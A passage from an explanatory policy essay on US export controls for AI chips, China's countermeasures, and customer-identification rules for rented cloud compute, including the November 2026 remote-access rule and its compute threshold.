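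Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). He now believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but said that the company had complied with the rules (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a proposal before Congress, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, a modern version of CoCom's monthly visits to Soviet computers. This could catch diverted shipments, but not a subsidiary that installs the chips where it said it would.

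A Chinese company on the Entity List can also get chips by having an unknown design firm order them from TSMC on its behalf. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) that ended up with Huawei. BIS responded by requiring chip factories to presume that certain powerful designs were AI chips unless the designer could show otherwise. In May 2026 Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the non-enforcement policy had weakened this requirement too. The November rule tightened the requirement again.

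### How much computing power China has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected how many AI chips each country would have at the end of 2025. It left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| United States | 14.3 million |
| China, A800 and H800 | 0.79 million |
| China, H20 and a similar model | 1.9 million |
| China, made by Huawei | 1.9 million |
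| China, total | 4.6 million |

By this count, the United States had about three times as many chips as China, and its chips were better on average. About 59 percent of China's chips had come legally from Nvidia, in versions designed to comply with the American rules.

The details of those rules mattered more than the chip counts suggest. If half of the 790,000 chips in the first group were H800s, the group has almost twice the processing power of the 1.9 million H20s. China may therefore have bought more processing power in one year under a badly drawn threshold than in the following two years under a better one. Smuggling also matters more than the number of chips suggests. If the median estimate for 2024 is right and the chips were H100s, the 140,000 smuggled chips would have more processing power than 900,000 H20s. The H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than its TPP suggests,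 but training a new model depends more on raw processing power.

China can also make less than Huawei's share suggests. Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, and if Allen is right, TSMC in Taiwan made many of those dies before anyone noticed. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC does make 7-nanometer chips with older lithography machines, by printing each layer in several passes. Harithas reports that Huawei was testing its own version of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, with volume production planned for 2027. Such plans often slip, and Harithas expects China to hide its failures and successes, so outsiders may learn of a breakthrough a year or two late.

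### What China did in return

China has responded by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips as well as by building a substitute. In July 2025, soon after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

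In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites and apps, and technology that is already public. These exemptions are wide, since China's leading models are mostly open and anyone can download them. For now the proposal does more to give China a negotiating position than to restrict access to its technology.

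Farrell and Newman argued in *The Weaponized World Economy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that other states were now retaliating against the United States with the methods it had used on them. China, they wrote, had studied American export controls and built a similar legal apparatus, and it also held chokepoints. Meanwhile, Washington was weakening the agencies that had made its own controls work.

The Busan exchange came a few months after they wrote, and it closely fits their argument. The United States widened a control, China responded within ten days where American industry had no quick alternative, and the United States withdrew the expansion within weeks. It kept the chip controls, though, and tightened them a year later, during the truce. China's hold on rare earths seems strong enough to stop some kinds of new restrictions, but so far it has not forced the removal of old ones. How long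 that hold lasts depends on how fast other countries open mines and refineries, and they have a reason to move faster each time China uses it.

### Whether the controls work

Chatham House argues that any single point of control will be circumvented, because smuggling is widespread and, more importantly, better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with American ones at a much lower price. It recommends combining limits on training runs, access to finished models and the use of cloud services.

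DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it first appears that efficient algorithms can make up for a lack of advanced chips. By its own account, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits in the 2022 rule. Its success is better evidence that the rule was poorly drawn than of what a lab could do without such chips. Efficient algorithms also spread quickly because researchers publish them, and an American lab with three times the hardware can use them too. They help a country reach a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to find security flaws in software, but are much less help in catching up with a rival that is also improving. People who disagree about the controls often disagree about whether they are meant to stop a country from reaching a fixed capability or from catching up.

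The proposed layers would not be independent either. Smuggling a chip into a Chinese data center avoids both the export rule and checks on cloud customers, and limits on access don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. Adding layers stops people who evade one control at a time, probably small companies and criminals more than a government.

Harithas thinks the controls will matter more later than they do now. China can collect its chips in a few places and match the largest American clusters of 2025, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps build clusters of 500,000. But if training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, a collection of smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones will not be enough. By his figures, a cluster of 500,000 would have taken 11 percent of China's chips at the end of 2025, and one of two million would have taken 43 percent. The argument assumes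 that model sizes keep growing and that Chinese factories do not catch up first. If either assumption fails, the controls will have delayed China by a few years and made it a determined competitor.

Huang's main worry is Huawei. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. In the same article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia would profit from chip sales to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

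Huang's argument was stronger in 2022. Selling chips cheaply to a country can discourage it from developing its own, but only if its government lets people buy them. Since 2025 China itself has protected Huawei's market. After Washington approved the H200, sales were at first less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, grew significantly for one quarter, and then stopped. Loosening American controls now would probably not persuade Beijing to rely on American chips again, but it would give Chinese labs more computing power in the meantime, which counts in favour of Amodei's position.

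The evidence so far suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without keeping it from them. CoCom had roughly the same effect on the Soviet bloc, though China wastes less of what it gets than the Soviet bloc did. The controls will face a stricter test if Chinese factories can supply millions of chips a year, because under the substitution formula each of Huawei's gains reduces the harm from an American cut-off. The harder China finds it to make good chips, the more the controls matter, and the more it will pay for chips in Johor or rented time on someone else's.

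## Customer checks on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy AI chips can rent them. Its engineers open an account with a data center in, say, Malaysia, upload a program and data, pay by the hour, and receive the results over the network. Because no chip goes to China, most such rentals fell outside American export rules until November 2026.

US export rules applied to items that moved. In January 2009 BIS advised that they did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It similarly treated a foreigner's download of a program as an export, but not their use of it on an American server, as long as they received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

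BIS narrowed this position slightly in 2025. It warned that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Baker McKenzie explains. Ordinary commercial rentals remained legal.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider deals with its customers every day, so it knows more about them than a chip seller does, but it knows much less about what they use the computing power for than about who they are.

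| Question | What the provider has | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, company papers, payment details | A reseller, subsidiary or shell company |
| How much compute do they use? | Exact billing records | Other accounts with other providers |
| What kind of job is it? | Power use, traffic between chips, length of the run | Unusual or disguised jobs |
| What is it for? | Usually only the customer's word | Encryption, and purposes that look alike |

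Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging updates. Serving a finished model involves many short jobs, and their number rises and falls with the time of day for its users. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that providers could therefore tell what type of job a customer was running, and how much compute it had used, mostly from non-confidential information they already held.

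It is much harder to check what customers use the computing power for. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's services. It said it had not looked at the customer's content but had found supporting evidence in its own business records, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. The records helped Microsoft check the journalists' report, but had not led it to discover the problem beforehand.

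Resellers hide who is using the chips as well as what they are used for. If a provider leases 2,000 chips to a local company that sublets them, the provider's billing records show a single local customer and nothing suspicious.

### A rule written for hackers

The first American plan to make cloud companies identify their customers was a response to foreign hackers, not AI. The hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and networks, to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

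No proposal appeared for three years, and by then the government had also turned its attention to AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed a broad order that, among other things, asked for reports when foreigners used American clouds to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. That month Janet Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which gave a fuller rationale for customer checks. They argued that controlling access to compute was more precise than controlling chip sales, since a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Under their scheme, providers would check only customers above a threshold, which the government would keep adjusting so that ordinary developers stayed below it.

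BIS's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, combined the two orders (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). Providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024). They would also have to report large AI training runs. The department could then block or restrict certain customers (Wilson Sonsini, *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*).

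The purpose of the customer checks widened before anyone had carried them out. The formal change was modest, because the AI reports still concerned models that might help hackers, but it shifted the government's interest from who was renting a server to what they were building on it.

Mayer Brown (2024) compared the identity checks to those that banks have made for many years. But i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, said in its comments that the definition of an IaaS product lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a compliant "risk-based" program would look like. The second complaint is serious because a vague duty backed by fines gives companies reason to turn away customers who have done nothing wrong.

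President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in text collected that March. BIS instead used export law when it acted on rented chips.

### A bill in the Senate and a condition on the H200

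The 2018 export control act covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country), but it does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a US House bill, would add remote access to the activities that export controls can cover. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, though the bill does not lower the standard of proof for crimes. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules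 but would not need their approval.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie thought the bill's support might let the Senate pass it by unanimous consent, but in August PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it with the Senate Banking Committee. In July, three other chip bills were on their way into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to a news item republished by Senator Banks' office as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which did not mention the Remote Access Security Act.

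Meanwhile, BIS attached customer checks to individual sales. Under the January 2026 policy that opened the way for H200 exports to China, the Chinese buyer has to screen its own users, and the exporter has to list any remote users with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents the chips out, Baker McKenzie reports, the exporter must also verify two commitments:

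- The weights of models trained on the chips will not go to any user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.
- Prohibited users will have no direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

These conditions apply to what the chip produces as well as to the chip itself, and they are hard to enforce. The company doing the screening is in China, and China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval. BIS could refuse the next licence if it suspected a breach, but that threat is weak against a buyer whose own government discourages the purchase. Nvidia shipped few H200s before it stopped in November, so the checks have had little testing.

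### The rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not license rentals directly. BIS said it was meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments.

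In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the government can infer from someone's conscious disregard of the facts. An exporter who sells 4,000 chips to an operator that advertises a Chinese AI lab as its main client cannot avoid liability by not asking who will use them. According to the rule's preamble, as quoted by Johnson, data centers and exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership.

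The test applies at the time of each transaction, and BIS also covers later changes in use. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys chips for local universities and two years later leases 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Beijing company. The lease is a new transfer that needs its own licence, even if the operator bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement. Export rules normally exempt foreign products with small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

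The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A larger gap is that the rule, as worded, does not seem to reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Installing a chip in an American data center is not an export, and an in-country transfer takes place in a foreign country. The House bill could reach such a company.

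Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is losing access to new chips. Public comments close on 19 January, 29 days before the licence deadline, so BIS will have little time to make changes before operators have to comply.

The rule's treatment of past rentals may cause the most trouble. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Many operators bought their chips when BIS's published view was that renting them out was not an export, and as recently as May BIS told bona fide operators they could continue.

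### How much compute is "significant"?

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that the other chip rules use. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 330 |

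The number of chips allowed will fall as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit, as it repeatedly did with the old computer thresholds.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. That is about 57 days. On 760 chips the same run would take about 150 days, if the model fitted and the work divided evenly. A Chinese lab could therefore train a strong model of late 2024 in that time on a cluster no larger than the limit. It could not train a leading model that quickly. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need more than ten years to perform that many.

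The limit also applies when a company runs a finished model for its users. A lab can do more with 760 chips in this case, because it can download an open model instead of training its own.

### Splitting the work

According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers the combined compute that a data center provides to all companies from the listed countries. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each at one site would together exceed the limit. Splitting one account among several subsidiaries therefore does not avoid the limit, provided the operator knows who owns them.

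A customer can exceed the limit in total by dividing its work among several operators. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators has 3,500 chips, more than four and a half times the limit, but each operator stays under it and has no reason to know about the others. When a bank customer spreads suspicious payments among several banks, the banks' reports at least go to one government office that can compare them. An operator below the limit does not need a licence, so BIS may never receive the figures it would have to add up.

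BIS tried to anticipate part of this by counting the compute of "linked data centers" together. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected so closely that they pool their chips, pass work to each other and keep copies of the same data, in effect operating as one. The definition plainly covers a cloud company that runs three buildings as one system. It is less clear whether it covers rival companies' sites joined by the customer's own software, or two sites that one operator deliberately runs separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating compute for the listed customers from the rest, and identifies the aggregation rules as a topic for public comment.

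Splitting a large training run across distant sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. This makes the rule somewhat harder to evade. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, but these make training somewhat less efficient. Serving users, generating training data and testing many small models are all easy to split, as were some weapons calculations run on linked computers in the 1990s. The rule will probably restrict the largest training runs more than other work, and those runs may be BIS's main concern.

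### Objections

Cloud companies object first to the cost. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer renting 760 chips pays about $13 million a year, so a $50,000 investigation adds 0.4 percent. That expense is easy to justify, much more so than the expense of checking someone who buys a SIM card. But because the limit covers all listed customers together, an operator near it also has to find out who owns its small customers. Investigating a small customer could cost more than the contract is worth, which would make it cheaper to turn that customer away.

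Sastry and colleagues favour governing AI through compute, but they list threats to personal privacy and leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and developing monitoring that protects privacy. Counting chips addresses much of the concern because it doesn't require reading anyone's data. The exemption for recommendation systems makes it harder to stop at counting, because an operator has to know whether a customer's 2,000 chips are ranking videos or training a language model. If the traffic patterns don't show which, the operator must either look more closely or take the customer's word.

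American providers argued for years that strict checks would drive customers to foreign rivals. The 2024 proposal was open to that objection because it covered American providers and their resellers but not, for example, a Singaporean cloud company with its own Nvidia chips. The 2026 rule applies based on the chips used, so it covers the Singaporean company too. Operators could still avoid the rule by using Chinese chips, although Huawei has few to spare while it cannot meet demand at home.

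Allied governments may care more about sovereignty. The rule limits which customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia, under a law that Malaysians had no part in making. The usual reply, that nobody has to buy American technology and a seller may set conditions, is persuasive for future sales but much less so for chips bought before the condition existed. On similar grounds, European governments told their companies in the 1980s to defy the American pipeline ban. Southeast Asian governments have less room to do the same, because their data centers will need new chips within a few years.

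### When Microsoft cut people off

Two cases from 2025 involved email and office software, not AI chips, but they are good evidence of how a large provider behaves under sanctions.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred Americans from providing Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

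Both versions can be true, since one concerns a person and the other an institution. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether it or the court closed Khan's account, but the result for him was the same.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. Days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its email, work tools and data. EU sanctions do not bind Indian companies, and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted unilaterally and without notice even though Nayara had paid for its licences in full. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July, before any ruling. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

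Microsoft has a large European business to protect, so it may have obeyed the EU in India more out of caution than legal duty. The same uncertainty surrounds Apple's removals. Nayara's lawsuit seems to have helped, but Microsoft did not say why it reversed its decision, and the Indian government's displeasure would also have been a reason. Nayara could also sue in its own country, where Microsoft wanted to keep doing business. A Chinese lab would have a much harder time if its operator in Johor dropped it to stay on good terms with BIS, because the operator has far more to lose from BIS than from the lab.

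The Khan affair made European customers warier of depending on Microsoft. The company had promised in April 2025 to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, but the ICC did not rely on that promise. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government. An office can replace its word processor in months, but a customer renting 760 H100s cannot yet download a substitute for the chips.
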